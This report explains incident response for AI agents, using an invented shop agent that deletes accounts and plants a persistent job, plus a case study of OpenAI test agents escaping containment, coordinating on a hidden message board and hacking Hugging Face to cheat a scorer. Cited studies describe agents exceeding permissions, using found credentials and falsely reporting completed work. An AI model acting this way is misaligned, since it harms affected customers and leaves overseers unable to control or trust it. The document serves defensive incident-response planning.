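# Incident response for deployed AI agents and the conditions for widening their autonomy

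## What an AI agent incident is and what responding to one means

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal someone has given it, for example by editing files or sending payments. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and keep records. When an agent does damage, people have to notice the damage, stop the agent, repair what they can and decide whether to let it run again. Security teams call this work incident response. They developed it for computer break-ins and are now adapting it to agents.

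Suppose a customer asks an online shop to correct the delivery address on one order. The shop's customer-service agent can change records in the customer database. It finds three accounts under the same surname, takes them for duplicates, merges them and deletes the two that look spare. Then it tells the customer that the address has been corrected. Two other customers have lost their order histories, and the shop will probably find out when one of them complains.

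The shop is invented, but tests have produced milder versions of the same problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which tests service agents with simulated customers, describes an airline agent that could not change a customer's cheap ticket, so it offered and booked a second flight, which the task did not call for. In another conversation, an agent changed the item in an order before updating the delivery address, which made the address impossible to change.

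An agent's *permissions* are the actions that its accounts and tools allow. The shop's agent could delete accounts, which it didn't need to do to correct an address. An agent's *autonomy* is how much it may do without a person's approval. This depends partly on its permissions and partly on the limits set by the people who run it. For example, the shop could have kept the agent's permission to delete accounts but required an employee to approve each deletion.

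Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models as agents in ten simulated business systems, including customer records and support tickets. The agents could attempt any change without prior human review, but a gateway blocked and recorded every attempt. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, such as a false claim or a disclosure of confidential data, and every model committed at least one. The researchers built a temptation into every task, so the 40% does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

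An *agent incident* is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or break the limits set by its operator, the organisation that runs it, whether through the agent's own error or an outsider's manipulation. Many of these limits are unwritten. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent how to publish a new release of a program. If the agent explains the steps and then publishes the release itself, it has acted without authorisation, which the study rates as severe.

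### How it differs from an outage or a break-in

Everything in the shop worked, including the database, which carried out valid commands from a valid account. An outage is different because a system stops working, and the people who rely on it tend to notice.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the general guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate the law or an organisation's security and acceptable-use policies. This definition could be read broadly enough to cover an agent's actions, but the seven examples that follow it all involve an attacker.

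An agent incident may have no attacker, in which case a responder who starts by looking for an intruder will waste time. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, confronted agents with ordinary errors such as a missing file or a dead web page, and in most runs the agents did something unsafe while trying to finish the task. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice form failed to load.

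Security teams usually find intruders through things that do not belong, such as malicious software or a stolen password. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026) that an incident involving an AI system need not include any of these. They write mostly about attacks, but the point applies more strongly to an agent that errs on its own, because the operator issued the agent's credentials. The deletion of two customers' accounts looks the same on the network as any other successful request.

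An agent can also find valid credentials that nobody meant it to have. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open models against nine kinds of database and left an administrator's login details in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents read those details and used them, mostly after the database had denied one of their requests. This was rare overall, but Qwen3.5-9B did it in 20 of the 70 trials where it found the login.

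Another difficulty is that engineers often find the cause of a software fault by making it happen again, but an agent given the same instructions may behave differently on the next run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave most of their 12 models the same five file-review tasks, 20 times each. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of its 100 runs, and in 39 others it falsely claimed a complete review. As Meghnagi and colleagues note, investigators therefore have to reconstruct events from logs instead of rerunning the system. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece by a lawyer who advises companies on data incidents, lists prompts, outputs, session context, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls as evidence to save before it disappears.

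An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. False claims about actions or records were the most common violation that Sadon and colleagues found, in 290 runs. Typically, the gateway refused a change, and the model then told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported repairing a database's set-up routine, although its code discarded every command. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' own accounts, counts 679 cases of agents misreporting what they had done.

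None of this requires an intention to deceive. Tests of file reviews don't show how agents report damage, but Kaya and colleagues measured this and found that missing reports were a larger problem than inaccurate ones. After doing damage, agents failed to give a usable report at least one time in five, mostly because they ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed or denied the change, and the true share may be higher because the scoring let some misleading reports pass.

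A responder needs the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records that an agent leaves: its plan and its report, which are text the agent wrote, and its log, the sequence of tool calls it executed. In the shop, only the log would contain the two deletions.

### The US definitions of October 2026

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by an AI agent. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where NIST's slides from May used "AI". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though the document says they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

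It defines a *control incident* as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The harm need not involve hacking, and can include unauthorised payments or unauthorised messages to outsiders. A *near-miss* is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

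The shop's merge would probably count as a control incident, because nobody directed it and it went beyond the implied scope of correcting an address. Whether it was "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. If the agent had queued the deletions and an employee had happened to cancel them, the shop would have had a near-miss.

Now suppose one of the accounts held a hidden note telling the agent to merge and delete. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read. The same two accounts disappear, but a footnote in the US document treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had likewise classed prompt injection as an attack on AI, separate from harm through misuse or malfunction. NIST planned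 separate work on each category.

That division is more useful for writing guidance than for responding to incidents. In the first hour nobody knows why the accounts vanished, and responders need to stop the agent either way. The two causes also occur together. When Kaya and colleagues restricted their agents' permissions, instructions hidden in the data still accounted for between a third and just over half of the remaining loss of original records on four of the databases. The broader term *agent incident* covers both causes.

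An incident can also be harm that an agent causes by following instructions. In one task from the same study, the operator told the agent to remove everything from the live system except five named datasets. The list left out a backup copy of the orders, and agents deleted that backup. The operator had explicitly asked for this, so it is hard to call the deletion uninstructed, but the backup was still lost.

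The US wording does not fit customers well. It counts an action as uninstructed unless the operator or an adversary directed it, and an ordinary customer is neither. The second flight could therefore count as uninstructed even though the airline's customer agreed to it. This problem rarely arises in a laboratory, where the person who sets the task usually works for the operator. A company that deploys an agent to the public needs to decide in advance which actions its customers can authorise.

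### The stages of a response

The five stages in the US document are prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Nelson and colleagues split the respond stage into containment and eradication, which makes six stages.

- Prepare: limit what the agent can reach, build the means to stop it and rehearse their use, all before anything goes wrong.
- Detect: notice unexpected activity and establish whether it is an incident. The shop would have to spot that a request to correct an address had ended in two deletions.
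- Contain: stop the harmful activity and prevent its spread, for instance by suspending the agent and revoking its access to the database.
- Eradicate: remove the cause and everything that the agent left behind, such as accounts, scheduled jobs and stored credentials.
- Recover: restore the affected systems and people to a sound state, and decide when the agent may run again.
- Report: inform the people affected, the authorities where the rules require it, and others who could learn from the event. This begins well before recovery ends.

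Eradication is easy to skip when a good backup exists. In one part of their study, Kaya and colleagues used a script instead of a model to apply a fixed library of 22 mistakes to four databases. They then restored the data from the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes. This recovered every protected record, but on MySQL and MariaDB it left in place an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

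### Stopping an agent and recovering from what it did

Stopping an agent prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. Deleting an account takes one command, so the shop's agent could have finished before anyone tried to stop it. The loss then depends on what the system lets people undo. Kaya and colleagues tested databases with default settings and no backup. The share of trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from none of 432 on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure is probably too high, because the researchers had cleared a change log from which a real operator might have rebuilt some of the data. They also describe three real deletions of live databases, and in each case the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. In one, the agent had told the owner that a rollback was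 impossible.

A *rollback*, one means of recovery, returns a system to an earlier saved state. It can wipe out legitimate changes made since the save, and it has no effect on anything that has left the system. In 249 of the runs by Sadon and colleagues, models tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience. Outside a test, restoring a saved state would not bring that data back. The shop would have to restore two accounts, check whether any parcels had gone astray and write to two customers.

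It would also have to decide what to do about the agent. If the agent is still running when the accounts are restored, it could repeat the merge. One clean run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked when behaviour varies between runs. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that fixes such as rewritten instructions or a newer model can change behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so they want the system tested again before it returns to work.

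Guidance on responding to agent incidents is still new. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, still lists an update of the agency's general incident guide as future work. An organisation that runs agents therefore faces three questions without settled answers: what a rehearsed response to an agent incident involves, how the people who run a drill should judge the response, and whether the organisation should have to demonstrate recovery before it widens an agent's permissions. This report calls that last requirement a *recovery condition*. The third question depends on the first two, since nobody can sensibly require a demonstration without knowing what it should include and how to assess it.

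## Published guidance on responding to an agent incident, step by step

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover a whole response, from preparation to public reporting.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls on the agent<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors |
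| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Mitigating and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, links the practices to a summer in which several AI companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices suit AI laboratories better than companies that deploy agents, so those companies have to adapt them. The practices record expert judgement and draw on established cybersecurity practice, but guidance of this kind does not show that the steps work. The agencies expect the details to change with the technology.

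The invented online shop again serves as a worked example. At 14:05 on a weekday, its customer-service agent merges three accounts and deletes two of them, as before. This time it also schedules a job on the database server to find and merge more duplicate accounts. From 14:07, the job deletes two accounts a minute.

### What the shop needs beforehand

An organization needs an inventory of its agents that lists who is responsible for each one, which systems it can reach and which keys it uses to reach them. NIST, NSA and CISA include asset inventories and credential management among the established practices that their own practices build on. The inventory should also record where each agent keeps its memory, whether it can schedule jobs and which other programs use its keys.

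The inventory needs regular revision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, includes a scenario about a purchasing agent. Its owners check its permissions only when they first deploy it, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. A responder who switched that agent off using an outdated inventory would not know about the dependent agents until they failed.

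Under practice 1, an organisation gives an agent only the access its tasks require, writes instructions that state the limits of the task and assumes that the agent will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. If the shop had withheld permission to delete accounts, the incident would not have happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop should probably not have let an agent edit customer accounts at all.

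Practice 2 includes severity scoring for incidents and near-misses. The agencies name two factors, the actions the agent took and their effect on internal or external systems, but they have left the scores themselves for later. The shop therefore needs its own scale, which might look like this:

- Low: a control blocked the agent and no record changed. The support team reviews the log the same day.
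- Medium: the agent changed or deleted records, the harm has ended and the shop can restore them. The duty engineer may stop the agent without asking anyone.
- High: the harm is still spreading, has reached people outside the shop or may be permanent. The duty engineer stops the agent at once and calls the operations manager.

Each level authorises someone to act, which matters more than the exact boundaries between levels. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* is about outside intruders, but its main advice also applies to agents. Organisations should decide in advance which safeguards run automatically, who may respond without approval, and what only the service's owner may decide. The FBI cites one firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached, and an agent that already holds valid keys can do damage faster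 than that.

Johnson reports that the US agencies also want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That makes sense for a restart, but it could delay a pause by the minutes the FBI wants to save, unless the executives make the decision ahead of time and write it down. They could record it in the control policy described in Practice 1, which sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, with systems to enforce it automatically.

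### Noticing the deletions (14:41)

At 14:41 a customer phones because she cannot log in. The employee who takes the call finds no account in her name, although she has an order confirmation from last week. He reports this to the duty engineer, who opens the database log at 14:46.

The shop has lost 36 minutes by then. A simple rule under Practice 3, monitoring for unexpected activity, could have saved most of that time by raising an alert whenever a conversation about an address leads to a deletion. Ordinary security monitoring would be less likely to help, because the log contains only valid requests from a valid account.

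A company could also have a second AI model read the agent's transcripts. According to Johnson, the US agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading AI companies do almost exactly this in their test environments because they have too much data for people to read. A shop has far less data, and a rule about deletions doesn't require AI.

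The phone call matters too, because Practice 2 includes channels for outsiders to report incidents, and outsiders may be the first to know. If the employee had only apologised and opened a new account for the customer, the engineer would not have heard about the problem.

The engineer sees in the log that an account is being deleted every half minute, each time with the agent's database key. At 14:50 she rates the incident as high, without waiting to learn the cause.

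### Stopping the agent (14:52)

At 14:52, the engineer blocks the agent's network traffic at a monitored gateway, and employees take over the open chats. Under practice 1, the shop would have routed the traffic through this gateway beforehand and built a quick way to block it. A dependable stop acts on something the agent can't control. The engineer doesn't type an instruction to stop into the chat window because an agent in the middle of a task may not read a new message until it has finished, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown.

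Collecting evidence before shutting down the agent would be a mistake when two accounts are disappearing every minute. Yet the US list puts evidence (practice 5) before shutdown (practice 6), and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the two as a sequence. Advice on break-ins also sometimes favours waiting. A joint advisory summarised by Security Magazine warns that if responders act too early, the adversary may notice and change tactics. That risk doesn't arise if the agent has mistaken customers for duplicates, because there is no adversary. If an outsider planted the instructions, stopping the agent might alert that person, but the shop would still do better to save the accounts.

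The same advisory lists failure to preserve logs as a common error, and that warning does apply to agents. The engineer can stop the agent and keep the evidence by blocking its actions while leaving its process and memory untouched. A restart could wipe that evidence, which is why NHIMG, a website about machine credentials, recommends saving it first where the tools allow.

### Revoking the key (14:54 to 15:22)

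At 14:54 the engineer checks the customer table again and finds that accounts are still disappearing. The scheduled job runs on the database server, so its commands never pass through the gateway. She doesn't know the job exists. She sees only that someone or something is still using the agent's key, so she prepares to revoke it.

The response fails at this step. A colleague warns her that the program that prints parcel labels also uses the key, a dependency missing from the inventory. Revoking the key would halt dispatch shortly before the courier arrives. Only the operations manager can approve that, but he is in a meeting with his phone off, and the plan names no deputy. He agrees at 15:20, and she revokes the key at 15:22. In those 28 minutes the job deletes another 56 accounts, more than a third of the final total of 152.

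The *time to stop* is the time from an agent's first harmful action until its activity actually ends. Here it is 77 minutes. Measuring only until the agent went offline would give 47 minutes.

A separate key for the agent would have prevented the delay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against keys that never change or that several agents share, because attackers can steal them. Shared keys are also a problem because nobody can revoke one without breaking something else, as the shop found.

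The FBI recommends a short test in which the person who runs a service and the person who can protect it choose two protections, try each one, and then repeat an everyday task to see whether the service still works. If the shop had revoked the key on a quiet morning and tried to print a label, it would have discovered the connection with only a few parcels delayed.

An automatic limit would have helped even more. The FBI suggests that some containment, such as revoking a compromised credential, can happen automatically once predefined conditions are met. If the agent had had its own key and the database had suspended that key after ten deletions in an hour, the incident would have ended at 14:11. The shop would have to set the limit carefully, because staff soon disable one that keeps interrupting ordinary work.

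Revocation doesn't always take effect immediately. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer-support agent relies on stored decisions about what it may do, so an attacker who has taken over one of its components can keep using sensitive account functions. The engineer therefore watches the log until the first refused command appears at 15:23.

A blog post by the vendor Kovrr, *Agent incident response containment is the easy part*, gives a more optimistic account of this stage. It lists steps such as revoking the agent's tokens, freezing the software that coordinates agents and cutting outbound traffic, and estimates that they take minutes. That may be right for a team that has already separated its keys, but it wasn't for this shop, even though the engineer made no mistakes.

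### Saving evidence and searching for leftovers (15:25 to 17:00)

Kovrr expects reconstructing what an agent did to take longer than stopping it, as it does for the shop that afternoon. The engineer and a database administrator copy the gateway log, the database log, the agent's conversations and its memory to storage the agent has never been able to write to, so that it can't delete the copies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with broad write access that installs security updates and also deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider has asked it to tidy up. The advisory in Security Magazine recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year.

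The two of them trace the refused commands to the scheduled job and disable it at 15:35. Then they look for anything else the agent left behind. Under Practice 1, organisations should map in advance the places where an agent could leave something that outlasts its task, or could communicate without permission. According to Johnson, agents could use such places to leave notes for one another and collaborate in secret. In the shop, the two find a note in the agent's memory that customers with the same surname and town are duplicates. If that note had survived, a restarted agent might well have begun merging accounts again.

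They also have to find out which other keys the agent could have read. Kaya and colleagues found agents using an administrator's login they had come across in a database table, so revoking one key may not be enough. NHIMG advises treating every neighbouring account and key as suspect, and isolating the system at the same time as replacing the keys. Otherwise the attacker may still have an open channel into the system or keys that can be used later. NHIMG writes about attackers, but a leftover job can also use an old key.

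NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning the operator discards the environment after each task. This would shorten the search, because any note or scheduled job inside the environment would be deleted with it. However, the agent scheduled its job in the customer database, which is meant to last.

### Restoring the data (17:00 to 21:00)

The administrator loads the 14:00 backup on a separate server and copies the 152 deleted accounts back into the live database. Restoring the whole database would erase every order customers have placed since the backup. The surviving accounts take longer because each now mixes its owner's orders and addresses with somebody else's. She compares each account with the backup to separate the records, and an employee checks a sample by hand.

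The employee also finds that three parcels left before 15:22 with addresses from merged accounts. The shop had kept dispatch running to avoid late parcels, so some went to the wrong houses.

The US practices give little guidance on this step. The recover stage contains only practice 7, which concerns the agent's containment. When discussing preparation, NIST, NSA and CISA mention clean copies for recovery and drills of recovery plans as part of the established cybersecurity practice they build on. For the rest, a company would look to general guides, such as the one by Nelson and colleagues or CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which give civilian federal agencies standard procedures for handling incidents and recovering from them.

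### Telling the people affected (from 17:30)

At 17:30, before the restoration is complete, the head of customer service writes to the owners of the deleted accounts, using the list the engineer drew from the log. She has to warn them that strangers may have seen their addresses and past orders, and she also has to write to the customers whose accounts absorbed theirs. Exposing this data may create legal duties, so the shop's lawyer joins her. For this step the shop needs contact details stored outside the damaged database, a draft message and someone with the authority to send it.

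Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, which could include the company that supplied the agent and the developer of the model inside it. Either may have other customers with the same problem. The parties' responsibilities to one another remain unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

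Practice 9, notifying government, is voluntary like the rest, but the White House has been stricter with AI developers. Hoefer reports that its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a disclosure process for laboratories. The demand does not seem aimed at organisations that only run an agent.

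### Approving a restart

Under practice 7, an organisation checks and strengthens containment before it lets an agent resume. In a laboratory, containment would mostly mean the barriers around the test environment, while in a shop it means the agent's permissions and the means of stopping it.

The shop would verify containment by trying the old key, looking for new scheduled jobs and confirming that the gateway still blocks the agent. It would strengthen containment by withdrawing the permissions to delete accounts and schedule jobs, giving the agent its own key and naming a deputy for the operations manager. It would then repeat the stop and the revocation to check that they work and that parcels still leave on time.

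As its title suggests, the practice is more about limiting what the agent can do than about its judgement. That is sensible because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The shop can't be sure that new instructions have stopped the agent from merging strangers' accounts, but it can check whether the agent still has permission to delete them. A well-contained agent can still do harm within the permissions it keeps, so the shop should also run the original request many times against a copy of the database, with different names and addresses, before the agent serves customers again.

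Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives a similar reason for caution in much larger emergencies. If responders lift containment before removing the threat, they return to the conditions they started from. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a stricter rule for training new models, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced runs.

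Someone senior who has heard the risks should decide whether to restart the agent, in line with Johnson's account of the US guidance. The operations manager should not decide alone, because a longer pause would burden him most. Suppose a director approves the restart after six days, with the agent limited to address changes and an employee approving each one for the first month.

Practice 7 is narrower than a recovery condition because it applies only to an agent returning to work after an incident. A company that has never had an incident could follow it and still widen an agent's permissions without having tested whether the company can restore a deleted account.

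### Other frameworks, for companies and for emergencies

The Coalition for Secure AI published version 1.0 of its *AI Incident Response Framework* in autumn 2025. Hengesbaugh recommends it to organisations working out how to change their incident response as they deploy more AI. He writes that many already have tested plans for ransomware or stolen passwords, but few have updated those plans for AI. The shop is more like these organisations than like a laboratory. It already has a duty engineer and backups but lacks an entry for the agent's key.

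The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. The US agencies also build on those frameworks but put more emphasis on what is new about agents, especially that they act on their own and that the most advanced ones are skilled at hacking. For the shop, existing frameworks cover most of the work, except for the agent's memory, the scheduled job and the question of whether a repaired agent will work as intended.

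Two 2025 reports from the research organisation RAND address larger emergencies. Gruetzemacher describes the first, by Somani and colleagues, as a framework for preparing for and responding to a loss of control over AI, with an emphasis on organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. The second, by Vermeer, examines worldwide technical options, including shutting down the internet.

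Gruetzemacher's own framework concerns catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. He sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident, and the measures for more severe incidents do more damage themselves.

| Class | When an AI system deliberately undermines human control | When people lose control by accident |
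|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and production | Shutdowns across several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

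The two columns differ because an AI system working against its operators will adapt to each measure. For such a system, Gruetzemacher therefore proposes deliberate, authorised steps that grow more severe. An accident stops once something breaks the connection driving it, so for accidents he proposes automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges.

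Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher's framework largely excludes detection and verification. This uncertainty does little harm at Class 0, since a company can cut off an agent's access in either case, but it would matter a great deal at Class 2, where shutting off power could endanger people on life support.

Nothing in the shop goes beyond Class 0, but one of Gruetzemacher's arguments still applies. He expects decision-makers to authorise a shutdown more readily if they know its consequences will be manageable, so he wants societies to prepare for the effects of containment as well as for the incident. The shop's 28-minute delay is a small example. The engineer could have revoked the key at 14:54, but she had to wait because revoking it would stop the parcels and nobody had planned for that. With a stack of preprinted labels to keep parcels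 moving, she might have revoked the key early enough to protect 56 accounts.

### The organisations on the receiving end

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance's focus on laboratories gives the objection some support. The NSA (2026) later encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, but this still leaves out a company that uses no agents and has had its systems damaged by someone else's.

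In the agencies' favour, practice 2 gives affected parties a channel for reporting an incident, and practice 8 has the operator coordinate with them afterwards. Public reports under practice 10 could warn others. Beginning with the operator is also reasonable, since only the operator can switch the agent off and read its full log. Even with excellent guidance, the shop's customers could have done nothing about the scheduled job.

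The objection is stronger for an outside company. Suppose the shop's agent had instead placed hundreds of false orders with a supplier. The supplier could block the shop's account and cancel the orders, and general cybersecurity incident guides would help it with its own systems. But it would depend on the shop to find out whether the agent was still running, what else it had sent and whether it would return. The shop should cooperate under the practices, but they are voluntary, and the supplier has no part in the decision to restart the agent under practice 7. Guidance for the supplier would need to cover whom to call at the operator, which logs to request and what assurance to obtain before accepting the agent's orders again.

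## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Many had tasks they couldn't solve, so they looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. After a security alert first led its staff to the test, OpenAI repaired the damage once and started testing again. It shut the test down 22 days after the alert.

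No other agent incident has such a detailed public record. On 26 August OpenAI released a technical report that gives the times of many events to the minute, along with a shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did, but OpenAI's response and planned fixes were outside its scope. Almost all the evidence about OpenAI's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

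The incident is also poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would do something similar, because the setting was unusual. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally keep its models from hacking, to measure what they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can reduce how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

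The incident is better evidence about responders, who faced familiar problems such as an ambiguous alert, an outage and pressure to get back to work. Their situation was easier than most companies' would be in one respect, because no customer depended on the test and stopping it would have lost only research time.

### The decisions and the time between them

The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. They also used it to leave notes for other agents that were supposed to be working alone. The table is based on OpenAI's report, with times in UTC.

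| Date | What happened | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out Artifactory, and responders found that someone had taken it over | OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt version running at 01:16 on 6 July |
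| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 and had a new message board by 16:01 | Nothing, as no alert led to action |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 flagged odd use of Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | It blocked ExploitGym, cut network access and told Hugging Face |
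| 23 July | | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff found one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family | They shut it down |

The main intervals follow from these times and two events at Hugging Face. Agents first extracted data from its systems at 04:38 on 11 July, and their last recorded action there was at 14:14 on 13 July.

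| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First alert to taking Artifactory offline | 8 days |
| Rebuilt Artifactory to renewed internet access | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Renewed internet access to OpenAI's next alert | 11 days 12 hours |
| First data taken from Hugging Face to the last action there | 58 hours |
| First data taken from Hugging Face to OpenAI's first stop | 8 days 13 hours |
| Alert of 19 July to OpenAI's first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes |
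| First stop to the last checkpoint | 10 days |

The time to stop depends on which action counts as the first harmful one. Measured from the renewed internet access on 8 July, it was at least 11 days and 17 hours. For most of that time, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

The delay of five and a half hours on 19 July was also harmful. At 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 15:59 they had full control of a server, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. The alert had arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, which may explain some of the delay. The alert of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July also fell on weekends.

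The 27 June decision is harder to explain by slowness. The on-call staff had worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Monitoring and diagnosis had both worked, but the judgement that the run could continue was wrong. Agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory the evening before.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Staff may have seen the scan as part of the exercise, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A company that gives an agent wide permissions could make the same mistake, because harmful actions would resemble the agent's normal work. Written limits would help. If the plan had forbidden agents in this test to contact each other or scan the network, staff would only have had to check whether an agent had done either.

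### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI made substantial repairs before it resumed testing. It revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new workloads a shared password, closed the route agents had used to become administrators and limited the requests agents could send. It also told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. The rebuild wiped the message board, although OpenAI describes that as a side effect.

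Shortly before 13:00 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which was some evidence that the repairs worked. But those attempts tested only a few requests, and agents found another way out within a day of the restart.

Much of what had led to the first incident was still there. Agents could still reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. The test still contained tasks that may have no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent with a lot of time and a task it cannot solve has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

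The model hadn't changed either. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. In a later review, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had risen sharply during one of its training runs. Rebuilding a server doesn't remove habits a model has learned. The nearest equivalent for a deployed agent is its stored memory, which can also remain after a repair.

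According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board at the time, or understand what the communication between agents meant. But another internal team had already seen an agent use the board and reach the internet in late May, and the on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June.

The leaders treated the problem as a compromised server with a known flaw, which calls for a patch. If this information had reached them, they would have seen that a group of agents had repeatedly worked around its isolation, which was reason to doubt that any single patch would hold. Nobody can say whether they would have delayed the restart.

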